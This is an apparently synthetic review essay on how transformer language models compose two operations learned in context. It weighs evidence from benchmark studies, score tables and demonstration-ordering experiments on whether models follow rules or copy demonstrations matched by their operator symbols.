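# Do transformers rely on the operator or the content when they apply composed operations?

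## Composed operations, operators and content

Function composition is the application of one operation to the result of another. In g(f(x)), f is applied to x and g is applied to the result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the example "add 10, then double", which turns 699 into 709 and then into 1418. Large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, are constantly asked to compose operations, because people request far more combinations than any training text could contain. Researchers disagree about how well the models do this and, when they succeed, how they do it.

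A small version of the problem fits in a single prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, wrote prompts that introduce two simple operations, each with its own symbol, and then call for both at once:

| Part of the prompt | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites, alone | `* Dry Lie` | `Wet Stand` |
| Swap, alone | `Sad Less #` | `Less Sad` |
| Both together | `* Rich Humble #` | for the model to supply |

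The asterisk replaces each word with its opposite, so Dry becomes Wet, and Lie (as in lying down) becomes Stand. The hash sign swaps the two words. The last input carries both symbols, so both operations apply. Taking opposites turns Rich Humble into Poor Proud, and swapping the words then gives the correct answer, Proud Poor.

A demonstration is a solved input-output pair in the prompt, and the query is the unsolved input at the end. A simple demonstration shows one operation, while a composite demonstration shows two combined. Liu and colleagues add a composite demonstration to the prompt above, with the input `* Eager Proud #` and the output `Humble Listless`. An operator is a symbol in the input that marks which operation to perform, here `*` or `#`. The content is the demonstration's input and output words, which show what the operation does.

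Taking opposites and swapping give the same result in either order. Swapping Rich Humble gives Humble Rich, and taking opposites then gives Proud Poor, the same result as taking opposites first. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which operation came first, or whether there were two separate steps at all. Order does matter for adding and doubling. Doubling 699 and then adding 10 gives 1408, while adding 10 first gives 1418.

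Composition in this sense is also narrower than performing two operations. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024), whose test suite supplied the tasks for the later experiments, distinguishes composition by steps from composition by parts. In composition by parts, each operation applies to a separate part of the input. For example, `684 cat` becomes `685 CAT` when one operation adds one to the number and the other capitalises the word. The running prompt is composition by steps, since both operations act on the same two words. Xu and colleagues remark that people find this sort of generalisation trivial.

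### What the prompt has to supply

In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt alone, without any change to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The models in question can already produce the opposite of "dry" when someone asks in plain English, but they need in-context learning to link the asterisk to opposites in the running prompt. Both symbols are common in ordinary text, as multiplication signs, bullets and number signs, but none of those uses relates to opposites or to swapping words, so the link has to come from the demonstrations.

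Content can specify a task without an operator. The prompts of Khandelwal and Pavlick contain no operators, only ten solved pairs and a new input, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. One task is to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". By comparison, an operator is useless without solved pairs, since nobody could tell from `* Rich Humble` alone what `*` does.

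In the running prompt, the content of a demonstration shows what an operation is, and the operator shows which demonstrations are relevant to the query. A model that uses the prompt as its designers intended needs both. The common shorthand that a model relies on "the operator rather than the content" can therefore mislead, because a model that ignored the content of every demonstration could not have learned from the prompt what the asterisk means.

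### How an earlier symbol can affect a later answer

Matching by symbol requires some way for the asterisk in the query to make contact with the asterisk several lines earlier. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, attention provides it. The model splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one, which it updates layer by layer. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. For the current token it computes a score s_j for every token j up to that point, by comparing a vector derived from the current token with a vector derived from token j. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

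w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i),

and adds up a further set of vectors v_j, one from each token, in those proportions: Σ_j w_j v_j. The sum goes into the current token's own vector. A high score therefore means that much of what the model has stored at token j flows forward. Two asterisks enter the network as the same token, which makes a match between them one of the easiest for a head to pick up.

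The best-understood case of such matching is the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines it as a head that, given a text of the form A, B, …, A, predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. This takes two layers of attention. The earlier layer adds information about A to the position of B. In the later layer, the second A matches that information, and the head copies B as its prediction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a text that has already mentioned "Michael Jordan", where the next "Michael" should probably lead to "Jordan" rather than "Jackson".

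Applied literally to the running prompt, this mechanism would copy Dry, the token after the first asterisk, which is not part of the answer to `* Rich Humble #`. A useful mechanism would have to retrieve the operation that went with the asterisk, not the particular words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes induction in larger models as more complex than in the two-layer networks where researchers first found it, but still based on retrieval that depends on a match with an earlier stretch of text. This description is compatible with a looser variant of the induction head that retrieves a task instead of a token, but it doesn't establish that the model uses one here.

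### What following a rule demands

The standard for a correct answer comes from the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who understands the parts and how they fit together needs no further instruction. In `* Rich Humble #`, the parts are two words and two operators, and the structure applies both operators to the same pair of words, so the correct answer is Proud Poor.

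Philosophers dispute whether the principle of compositionality holds for natural languages. The standard difficulty is idioms such as "kicked the bucket", since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" gives little help with the meaning of the phrase. The running prompt's notation partly avoids this dispute because it is artificial and its designers stipulated what the symbols do. But the model is given only the demonstrations, and two simple demonstrations don't strictly imply that `*` and `#` keep their separate meanings when they appear together. The combination could have its own meaning, as an idiom does. One composite demonstration rules out most such meanings. Without one, the model's answer has to rest on an assumption of compositionality, which a human reader would make without noticing.

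Following a rule also means applying it in the same way whatever the words are. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, makes this a defining feature of symbolic systems. An operation that takes "P and Q" to "P" applies to anything of that form, however long or strange P and Q are. An operator does have a domain, so `* Seven Table` has no sensible answer because neither word has an opposite. Within that domain, the asterisk must do to Rich Humble exactly what it did to Dry Lie. Composition is hard because the asterisk must also make the same contribution when there is a hash sign at the end of the line.

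The dispute over neural networks began with Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper. They argued that nothing in a network's design guarantees that if it can represent "John loves the girl", it can also represent "the girl loves John". A system that builds both from the same parts gets the second ability with the first. The dispute is still open. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that a network trained specifically for compositional skill struggles with rules even slightly unlike those in its training data. Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, still see a gap between networks and people, but think it is smaller than ever.

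### Two readings of "relying on the operator"

Liu and colleagues replaced the content or the operator in the demonstrations and concluded, roughly, that a model's answers depend heavily on which symbols are present. They tested twelve open models, from the first Llama to Llama 3.3 and two distilled DeepSeek models, all much less capable than the systems of December 2026. Their conclusion fits two quite different accounts of what such a model does.

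On one account, the model learns rules from the demonstrations and uses the operator to identify which one to apply. It learns that the asterisk stands for opposites and the hash sign for a swap, and it applies each operation wherever its symbol appears.

On the other account, the model matches the symbols in the query to those in an earlier demonstration and copies the choice of operation. It must still produce Poor as the opposite of Rich, since no demonstration contains that pair. The asterisk matters on this account only because it makes one line of the prompt resemble another. Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison with a phrase book fits here, because a traveller can learn any entry without learning the rest but can't use the entries to build a sentence that the book leaves out.

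A rule-follower and a copier both answer the simple query `* Hot Tall` with Cold Short. They differ on `* Rich Humble #` when the prompt holds only simple demonstrations. The rule-follower answers Proud Poor. The copier has two partial matches and no example of using both, so it answers Poor Proud if it copies the asterisk demonstrations and Humble Rich if it copies the hash demonstrations. If the prompt also includes a composite demonstration, the copier has a full match to imitate and may well answer Proud Poor too. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of rule-following whenever the prompt already contains the combination. A wrong answer doesn't prove copying either, because a model might have learned both rules but failed to recognize that the query calls for both.

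A more radical worry is that no number of right answers can show which rule is being followed. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes this worry from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition and a function called "quus" equally well. Quus gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so past practice doesn't settle whether 68 and 57 make 125 or 5. The same problem arises for the asterisk, because the rule "take opposites, unless a hash sign is also present" agrees with every simple demonstration anyone could write.

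Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of cases does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule. The logic is hard to fault, but it applies equally to people, and taken strictly it would make every test worthless. Experimenters can accept a weaker version and rule out only the alternatives to the rule that a transformer might plausibly have learned. The most plausible of these is copying by symbol, so they need inputs on which the rule and copying predict different outputs.

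Transformers can at least learn to follow rules. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer trained on pairs of operators drawn from seven operations on binary numbers, such as AND, XOR and a shift to the left. Each input held five numbers, four of which determined the two operators. The model had to name the operators and apply them in turn, the second one to a new number. It was trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and tested on the missing one. When the experimenters replaced the operators' names with arbitrary letters, accuracy stayed comparable on three of the four missing pairs they examined closely and rose by 10.6 points on the fourth, which they attributed to chance variation between training runs. The result therefore did not depend on familiar names. But this model learned its operators through weight updates during training, and it inferred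 them from numbers instead of reading them off a symbol. A general-purpose language model with a few demonstrations in its prompt is in a much weaker position.

Outputs alone may not settle the question either. Vegner et al. (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned the representations inside a system, while most tests of neural networks measure behaviour. A model could behave systematically on every input in a test and still be using a method that would fail on the next input.

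When a model's answer depends on the asterisk, the asterisk may select an operation, which the model then applies to any suitable words and alongside any other operator. Alternatively, the asterisk may select an earlier demonstration, and the model may repeat what was done there. Counting correct answers is not enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

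## Choosing tasks and checking that the parts are learned

A wrong answer to `* Rich Humble #` is evidence about composition only if the model can take opposites and swap words as separate operations. A model that had never worked out what `#` does would also get the combination wrong, whether or not it could compose operations. Most of the work in designing a composition test goes into ruling out such explanations.

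### What makes a task usable

As in the running prompt, the link between symbol and operation has to come from the demonstrations, or the experimenter would learn little from changing them. Xu and colleagues chose unusual notation and reused symbols, so that `@` adds two numbers in one task and gives the remainder after division in another. They concede that the models may have seen something similar in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, but think this highly improbable.

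Familiar words are harder to exclude. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in a composition benchmark with words that pretrained models had not seen before. The pretrained models' scores dropped drastically, while those of models without pretraining did not, so familiarity with the words probably accounted for part of the apparent skill. The running prompt consists of ordinary English words. That does little harm when comparing simple and composite queries built from the same sort of words, but it would make the prompt a poor basis for ranking models against each other.

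The combination also has to be moderately difficult, as Liu and colleagues point out, because uniformly high or uniformly low scores leave nothing to investigate. The right difficulty depends on the model. In 2024, Llama3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, already scored 100% when it had to capitalise a word and add one to a number in the same input. Tasks designed for the open models of 2023 and 2024 are probably too easy for many systems in December 2026, so anyone repeating these experiments on them would need harder tasks.

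Some operations are harder to mark than others. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), every operation turns a string of characters into exactly one other string, and the model has to put its result in a labelled field, so a program can check it against the correct string. Opposites are harder to mark because a word can have more than one. The answer key for the running prompt gives Listless as the opposite of Eager, but "reluctant" would do just as well. The nine models in Xu and colleagues' main comparison scored between 51% and 68% on opposites alone, which may reflect problems with the answer key as much as the models' mistakes. Some combinations of operations also have two defensible answers. In `8 # 9 @ 7`, `#` means "add the two numbers, then add one" and `@` means "take the remainder". Adding first gives 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 7. Taking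 the remainder first turns 9 into 2, and 8 + 2 + 1 is 11. Xu and colleagues accept both answers.

### Eight simple tasks in four settings

Xu and colleagues built their test suite from eight simple tasks. Five operate on words: capitalise, swap two words, add two numbers written as words, give the past tense, and give the opposite. The other three operate on digits: add one, take a remainder, and add two numbers and then add one. They joined these tasks in pairs and tested each pair in four settings. In two settings, the model must perform one operation alone. In the third, it must perform the combination after seeing only simple demonstrations, and in the fourth, it must do so after seeing composite demonstrations. Each prompt held ten demonstrations, and they ran each setting three times with 100 queries.

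The setting with composite demonstrations serves as a ceiling. It doesn't require composition, but it does show whether the model can produce the right output at all. These are the scores of Llama2-70B, an open model from 2023, in percent:

| Combination | Each part alone | Both, after simple demonstrations | Both, after composite demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise, swap | 100, 100 | 37 | 100 |
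| Capitalise, add two numbers | 99, 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Past tense, swap | 99, 100 | 62 | 98 |
| Opposite, swap | 65, 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Capitalise, add one | 99, 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Past tense, add one | 100, 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Remainder, add two numbers plus one | 43, 90 | 1 | 12 |

Capitalising and swapping give the clearest result. Llama2-70B makes no mistakes on either operation alone, or on the combination when the demonstrations include it. When they show only the separate operations, it gets 37% of the combined queries right. So it can perform the operations separately and together, but it mostly fails to work out from separate demonstrations that the query calls for both. GPT-4 failed on the same pair. Given `( * pie * sports )`, where the asterisk means "capitalise" and the brackets mean "swap", it answered `sports * pie *`, swapping the words and moving the asterisks with them as if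 they were text. This is a single printed example and not a score, though Xu and colleagues saw the same failure in Claude 3.

The models may simply have lacked information about the symbols. Xu and colleagues put a short explanation of the symbols, in words, at the start of the prompt, and found that instructions of this kind helped open models little. But the asterisk is defined as swapping in their printed explanation and used for capitalising in their printed prompts, so it's hard to know how much the explanation could have helped.

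On opposites plus swapping, all nine models scored 0% after simple demonstrations only. A strict answer key can't explain this, because Llama2-70B matched the key on 65% of opposites and should have scored well above zero if composing the tasks hadn't lowered its accuracy. A score of zero also can't reveal any further decline. When Liu and colleagues later showed that extra simple demonstrations make this combination harder, they used prompts that also contained composite demonstrations.

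The remainder task is a poor test of composition for these models because most of them hadn't learned the parts. Xu and colleagues single it out as the combination with the worst performance and no improvement in larger models. But the nine models scored only 5% to 43% on remainders alone, and even with composite demonstrations they scored at most 13% on the combination. The nine combinations that Liu and colleagues later used include neither remainders nor "add two numbers plus one".

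### Why separate inputs might be easier

The two highest-scoring combinations are the two that involve composition by parts, where each operation has its own piece of the input, as in `684 cat`. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call confined support. Roughly, a model keeps different kinds of information about an input in different regions of its vectors. If each operation depends only on its own region, the model can handle them separately without interference.

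They prove a version of this for a much simpler network, with a single layer of attention and no exponential weighting. Each input is a vector x, and each output is a vector y with one slot per task. Leaving out a rescaling, the network's output for a query x_q is

ŷ = Σ_i (x_i · x_q) y_i,

so every demonstration contributes its own output in proportion to how far its input overlaps with the query. In their toy case, the first two numbers of x stand for red and blue and the last two for circle and square. A demonstration of "red" has the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output (1, 0), and a demonstration of "circle" has the input (0, 0, 1, 0) and the output (0, 1). A red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0). It overlaps equally with both demonstrations, their outputs add up to (1, 1), and the network has classified the colour and the shape correctly without ever having seen a red circle. With colour demonstrations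 alone the sum would be (1, 0), which leaves the shape undecided.

For operations that depend on overlapping features, Xu and colleagues prove that mixing the two kinds of demonstration brings no benefit in at least one case. This is a much weaker result than a proof that overlap causes failure. The theory also gives each operation its own slot in the output, even when the inputs overlap, so it doesn't model passing the result of one operation to the next. It is therefore a better explanation of why composition by parts is easy than of why composition by steps is hard.

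The scores fit the account only in part. This is how the first generation of Llama models did on five of the combinations, in percent, after simple demonstrations only:

| Combination | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise, swap | 0 | 30 | 16 | 13 |
| Capitalise, add two numbers | 3 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| Past tense, swap | 57 | 34 | 46 | 5 |
| Capitalise, add one | 57 | 60 | 69 | 99 |
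| Past tense, add one | 40 | 44 | 14 | 74 |

The 65B model fits the account, scoring 99% and 74% on separate inputs and 13% or less on shared ones. The 30B and 7B models do not. The 30B model scored 14% on past tense plus adding one, although it did each part perfectly alone, and the 7B model scored 57% on past tense plus swapping, where both operations act on the same words. Outside the Llama family, Mistral 7B scored 71% on past tense plus adding one, and the larger Mistral 8x7B scored only 46%.

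With 100 queries, the standard error of a score is at most about five percentage points, so chance could explain the difference between 16% and 13%, but not large reversals such as the drop from 57% to 5%. Xu and colleagues conjecture that some unknown bias from pretraining causes the 65B model's low scores, which leaves them largely unexplained. Larger models don't always score lower. On capitalising plus swapping, Llama3 went from 52% at 8B to 72% at 70B.

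The scoring favours separate inputs. Xu and colleagues call their measure exact-match accuracy, but they compute it as the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the right answer. A model that only ever performs one of the two operations would answer `684 cat` with `684 CAT` or `685 cat` and get half marks. It would answer `( * bell * ford )` with `BELL FORD` or `ford bell` and get nothing if the words have to match in position and in capitals. It would then score 50% on the first combination and 0% on the second without composing anything. The 57% and 60% of the two smallest Llama models on capitalising plus adding one are therefore not very impressive. Scores of 97% or 99% do require both operations, so separate inputs still have an advantage, at least for the largest models.

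A further difference, which matters more for the question of operators and content, is that capitalising plus adding one involves no operators. Its simple demonstrations turn `435` into `436` and `cow` into `COW`, so the model can infer what to do from the kind of item. It can succeed on `684 cat` by treating each item as the prompt treated earlier items of that kind, and it never has to recognise that two symbols apply to the same words. The high scores might therefore come from the separate inputs or from the absence of symbols that the model has to interpret jointly, and this comparison can't distinguish the two. Testing an input such as `* cat 684 #`, where each symbol governs its own item, would help to separate these explanations.

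### Testing each part alone

A recent experiment with coloured grids makes the case for single-operation controls better than the language tasks do, because some of its single operations turned out not to work. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) studied a small model with 150 million weights that is neither a transformer nor a language model. It carries a memory from one demonstration to the next and solves puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver infers how a grid is transformed from a few solved pairs. Each grid in this experiment had a three-by-three pattern in its top left corner. The model had to reflect the pattern, rotate it or swap two of its colours, either in place or while also moving it to a marked position. In the combined condition, the demonstrations showed the combination itself, as in the ceiling setting of Xu and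 colleagues. An answer counted as correct if either of the model's two candidates was exactly right.

| Operation | Alone | With relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 72 of 72 | |
| Rotation | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Reflection | 72 of 72 | 47 of 72 |
| Colour swap | 26 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The reflection result shows a failure of composition, since the model reflects perfectly and relocates perfectly but often can't do both together. The rotation result shows that relocation isn't an obstacle in itself. The zero for the colour swap is the most striking result but mostly the least informative. The 72 outputs came from three families of patterns, 24 from each. In the two families with shuffled colour layouts, the model managed the swap by itself only once in 24 attempts, so there was almost nothing to compose. In the third family, where the colours kept a fixed layout, it must have solved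 all 24 swaps without relocation, yet it solved none with relocation. That looks more like trouble with composition, although the fixed layout may have let the model learn something narrower than a colour swap, which then failed when the pattern moved.

These numbers are also evidence against overlap as a complete explanation. Reflection and rotation both rearrange the pattern that relocation moves, so they overlap with relocation about equally, yet one combines with it perfectly and the other fails a third of the time. Language models may differ from this model in that respect.

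A model's score on a part can also depend on how the part is posed. Engdahl and colleagues found that their model solved 80% to 100% of gravity puzzles written by people, but only 2.9% of puzzles about gravity and stacking written by GPT-5.6. Testing the part in one form and the combination in the other could therefore create an apparent composition failure or hide a real one.

Average accuracy on each part is good enough when a model is near 100% on both, but lower averages are hard to interpret. If a model gets each of two parts right on 80 items out of 100, it may get both right on anywhere from 60 to 80 items. A combined score of 60 could then mean that composition never failed, or that it failed on 20 of the 80 items where the model got both parts right. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoid this problem by checking every step on the same item. They take the items on which the model gets every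 step right and measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of those items on which it gets the combination wrong. They test the second step on the correct result of the first. Where a task can also run in the other order, they require the model to get those steps right too.

By this measure, Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed on 20% to 100% of the eligible items, depending on the task. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, and from 49% in GPT-4o to 18% in the reasoning model o4-mini. All of these models are well behind the systems of December 2026. The prompts contained composite demonstrations, which mostly restored performance in the models Xu and colleagues studied. But many of the tasks require recalling two facts, such as a book's author and then the author's year of birth, so the failures may have a different cause.

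Researchers in other areas take the same precaution. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, scores a combined instruction only after the robot has solved matching single-constraint tasks with the same physical set-up and candidate objects. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) studies models that learn the operations in training rather than from a prompt. Experimenters can observe each sub-task independently, and they made sure that a model had learned all of them before measuring how efficiently it learned to recombine them.

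The settings of Xu and colleagues don't check whether a model can choose an operation by its symbol. When they test capitalising alone, every demonstration in the prompt capitalises, so the model can reach 100% by doing what the demonstrations do, without using the asterisk. Engdahl and colleagues tested this kind of choice in puzzles where a marker in the corner of the grid determined which of two demonstrated rules applied. Their model solved 68 of 120. It solved 40 of 40 when the marker varied but always called for the same rule, so the difficulty was in using the marker to choose a rule, not in the variation itself. The corresponding control for the running prompt is a simple query, such as `* Hot Tall`, placed after simple demonstrations of both operations. If a model fails that query, it has a problem with `* Rich Humble #` that isn't due to composition.

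## Varying the demonstrations and sorting the wrong answers

Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that contained simple demonstrations of two operations and a few composite demonstrations that used both. They varied the number of demonstrations and found that adding simple ones usually lowered accuracy on composite queries. A model that follows the rules should do very well with such prompts, because the simple demonstrations show what each symbol does and the composite ones show that the two can occur together.

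Their twelve models were the first Llama (7B, 13B, 30B and 65B), Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Mistral 7B and 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, and two distilled DeepSeek models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The nine combinations paired opposites with swapping or past tense; past tense with swapping, capitalising or adding one; and capitalising with adding one, adding two numbers or swapping. Capitalising and swapping were combined in both orders, so that pair counts double in the averages.

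In the main experiment, each prompt held k simple demonstrations of each operation and k_c composite demonstrations, followed by a composite query. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of k from 2 to 30, and set k_c to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The longest prompts held 70 demonstrations, 60 of them simple. They ran 100 prompts for most combinations of operations, but the test suite only had enough material for 78 for opposites plus past tense, and 84 for past tense plus either adding one or capitalising. They repeated everything with four random orderings of the demonstrations and averaged the results.

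In slides for a workshop at the University of Hong Kong, Liu and colleagues also describe checks on nine of the models. Without demonstrations, accuracy on simple queries was close to zero, so the models had not already learned what the symbols meant. When the prompt contained only simple demonstrations, the models solved simple queries easily but did poorly on composite ones, as Xu and colleagues had found.

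### More simple demonstrations, fewer right answers

Adding composite demonstrations raised accuracy on composite queries, as expected, but adding simple ones usually lowered it. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% on average as k rose from 2 to 30. The averages at k = 2 and k = 30 each cover nearly 17,000 answers, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. Liu and colleagues saw the same trend for most models, combinations and values of k_c.

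Most of the exceptions are cases where a model scored near the ceiling. The smaller DeepSeek model seemed unharmed because it had reached its maximum accuracy on some of the easier combinations when k_c was large, but extra simple demonstrations could still lower its accuracy on others. Llama2-70B and Mistral 8x7B scored so high on many combinations that k made little difference, but they lost substantial accuracy on harder ones such as opposites plus swapping. A score near the ceiling can hide interference, because a model may assign less probability to the right answer and still give it. These exceptions are therefore weak evidence that stronger models, such as those of December 2026, are immune.

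Adding composite demonstrations also lowered accuracy on simple queries. This is hard to explain if the model has learned a rule for each symbol, since `* Hot Tall` contains no `#` and demonstrations that combine `*` and `#` give no reason to swap the words without it. It makes more sense if the model compares the query with whole demonstrations, because a composite demonstration also begins with `*` and so partially matches the query. If so, the extra wrong answers should often be Short Cold, with both operations applied. Sorting the wrong answers to simple queries would test this.

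Similar interference can occur without symbols or composition. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions from solved pairs. They then gave them prompts with pairs from a linear function followed by pairs from a quadratic one, and asked for another value of the quadratic. The error grew with the number of linear pairs and shrank as quadratic pairs were added, though by less and less. These transformers had never seen a switch within a prompt during training, and nothing marked the switch, so their difficulty is less surprising than that of a language model whose query contains both symbols.

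Llama-13B's decline may simply reflect that longer prompts are harder to use. Accuracy alone can't rule this out. The wrong answers are more informative, because if prompt length were the only problem, we wouldn't expect one particular mistake to be especially common.

### What each wrong answer reveals

Liu and colleagues noticed that the models often performed only one of the two operations. To measure this, they scored each output against three answers: the one for the combination, the one for the first operation alone and the one for the second operation alone. For `* Rich Humble #`, the possibilities are as follows:

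| Output | Operations that produce it | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Proud Poor | Opposites and swap | The combination |
| Poor Proud | Opposites only | The first operation |
| Humble Rich | Swap only | The second operation |
| Rich Humble, or anything else | Neither, or something unclear | None of the three |

The first three outputs are all different, so an output counts towards at most one of the three answers. The sizes of the three scores aren't comparable, though, because the answer key accepts only one opposite per word, while swapping needs no vocabulary. A model that answers "Proud Needy" has composed the operations correctly, but its answer doesn't match the key. The scoring therefore understates the combined and opposites-only answers relative to the swap-only ones. This matters much less when comparing the same score across prompts, and the argument relies on those comparisons.

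Liu and colleagues fixed the number of swap demonstrations at ten and the number of composite demonstrations at five, and then added demonstrations of opposites. In all three models whose results they plot, the outputs matched the opposites-only answer more often and the other two answers less often. Swap-only answers became rarer even though the prompt still contained ten swap demonstrations, so the demonstrations appear to compete with each other. If the longer prompt were making the models worse in general, there would be no reason for one single-operation mistake to become rarer while the other became more common.

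Two variations gave results that fit this. Adding demonstrations of opposites had the same effect when there were no swap demonstrations. When there were ten simple demonstrations of each operation, adding composite ones raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share that applied each operation alone. Liu and colleagues ran this second test with Llama2-70B on opposites plus swapping and with Llama2-7B on past tense plus swapping.

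### How literally to take "proportional"

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may match the query to demonstrations from any task, with a probability proportional to the number of demonstrations of that task. Taken literally, this gives definite predictions. With ten swap and five composite demonstrations, the shares of the outputs should be:

| Demonstrations of opposites | Opposites only | Swap only | Both |
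|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 67% | 22% | 11% |

The directions agree with what they observed, but strict proportionality can't be right in general. With 30 simple demonstrations of each operation and two composite ones, only 3% of the demonstrations are composite, yet average accuracy over the nine combinations ranged from 32.6% for Llama-7B to 80.8% for Llama2-70B.

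A looser version gives each composite demonstration a larger weight w than a simple one, so that the expected share of correct answers is

w·k_c / (w·k_c + 2k).

For Llama2-70B to reach 80.8% in this setting, w would have to be about 126, meaning that one composite demonstration counts as much as 126 simple ones. Llama-7B would need a weight of about 15. These figures are crude because they treat nine different combinations as one, but they limit how far it can be true that the models can't tell simple and composite demonstrations apart. Most of the models must have responded much more strongly to the demonstrations that resembled the query. They could still be copying, since a composite demonstration shares both operators with the query and a simple one shares only one. Proportionality may also be closer to the truth for opposites plus swapping, where Liu and colleagues first proposed it,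 than for the easier combinations that raise the average.

Research on prompts with mixed tasks gives the idea some independent support. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, describe a model's output roughly as a weighted sum over possible tasks:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt).

The second factor is the probability the model gives to each task after reading the demonstrations. In one experiment, the prompt contained 20 sums with answers in digits and 20 each with answers in English, French and Spanish words, in random order. For the query 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, though they would have been equal if they had matched the proportions of the demonstrations. A small transformer trained from scratch on simple retrieval tasks followed the proportions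 much more closely, and larger Qwen-1.5 models followed them better than smaller ones.

The query in that experiment was ambiguous because nothing in "91 + 83" determines the language of the answer, so it is sensible to go by how often each language appeared. The query `* Rich Humble #`, however, specifies both operations. If a model also divides its answers by frequency there, it is treating the query as ambiguous even though applying the rules would give a single answer.

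Frequency also affected which labels larger commercial models from 2024 chose. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, varied the share of positive diagnoses among the demonstrations in prompts with medical images. As that share rose, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave positive diagnoses more often, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. Choosing between two labels is very different from composing operations, so this result is a reason to test whether frequency affects composed operations in newer models, but not to assume that it does.

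### Why the order has to vary

The position of a demonstration in the prompt can affect how much it influences a language model's answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same four demonstrations moved the accuracy of a 2.7B-parameter version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93% when it labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The model tended to repeat labels that were common in the prompt and labels that appeared near the end, and the second tendency could outweigh the first. When the first three demonstrations were positive and the last was negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

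This complicates experiments that vary the number of demonstrations. Suppose every prompt begins with the composite demonstrations and ends with the simple ones. At k = 2, four simple demonstrations separate the last composite one from the query, and at k = 30, sixty do. A fall in accuracy could then come from the number of simple demonstrations or from the greater distance between the composite ones and the query.

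Liu and colleagues compared four orderings of the demonstrations on the task combining opposites and swapping, using Llama2-7B and Mistral 7B. One ordering was random, and the other three grouped the demonstrations by type, with the composite ones first, in the middle or last. Accuracy differed drastically between the four, so they used random orders everywhere else.

Random orders remove the bias of any one layout, but they don't fully separate frequency from position. With five composite demonstrations, the chance that the last demonstration in the prompt is composite is 5/9, or 56%, at k = 2, and 5/65, or 8%, at k = 30. A model that only imitated the last demonstration would therefore produce exactly proportional shares when averaged over many random orders, without using frequency at all. The high accuracies at k = 30 show that the models weren't doing only that, but some of the apparent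 matching by frequency could still be a preference for recent demonstrations. Sorting the outputs by both operation and which demonstration came last would show how much.

Shuffling may also make the task harder. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did better on a different compositional task when the prompt grouped related trials than when it interleaved them. Liu and colleagues might therefore have measured a different amount of harm if their prompts had not been shuffled.

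The order of demonstrations still affects newer models, though the typical effect on ordinary tasks is modest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models with up to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 Nano on classification and on problems such as school mathematics. Reordering a fixed set of demonstrations produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for choosing a different set. GPT-5 Nano was slightly more sensitive to the order than to the choice of demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) used demonstrations with written-out reasoning and found that, on reasoning tasks, sensitivity to order grew with the number of demonstrations, in contrast to earlier findings on other tasks. Four random orders may therefore be rather few for a prompt with 70 demonstrations, at least for judging a single combination.

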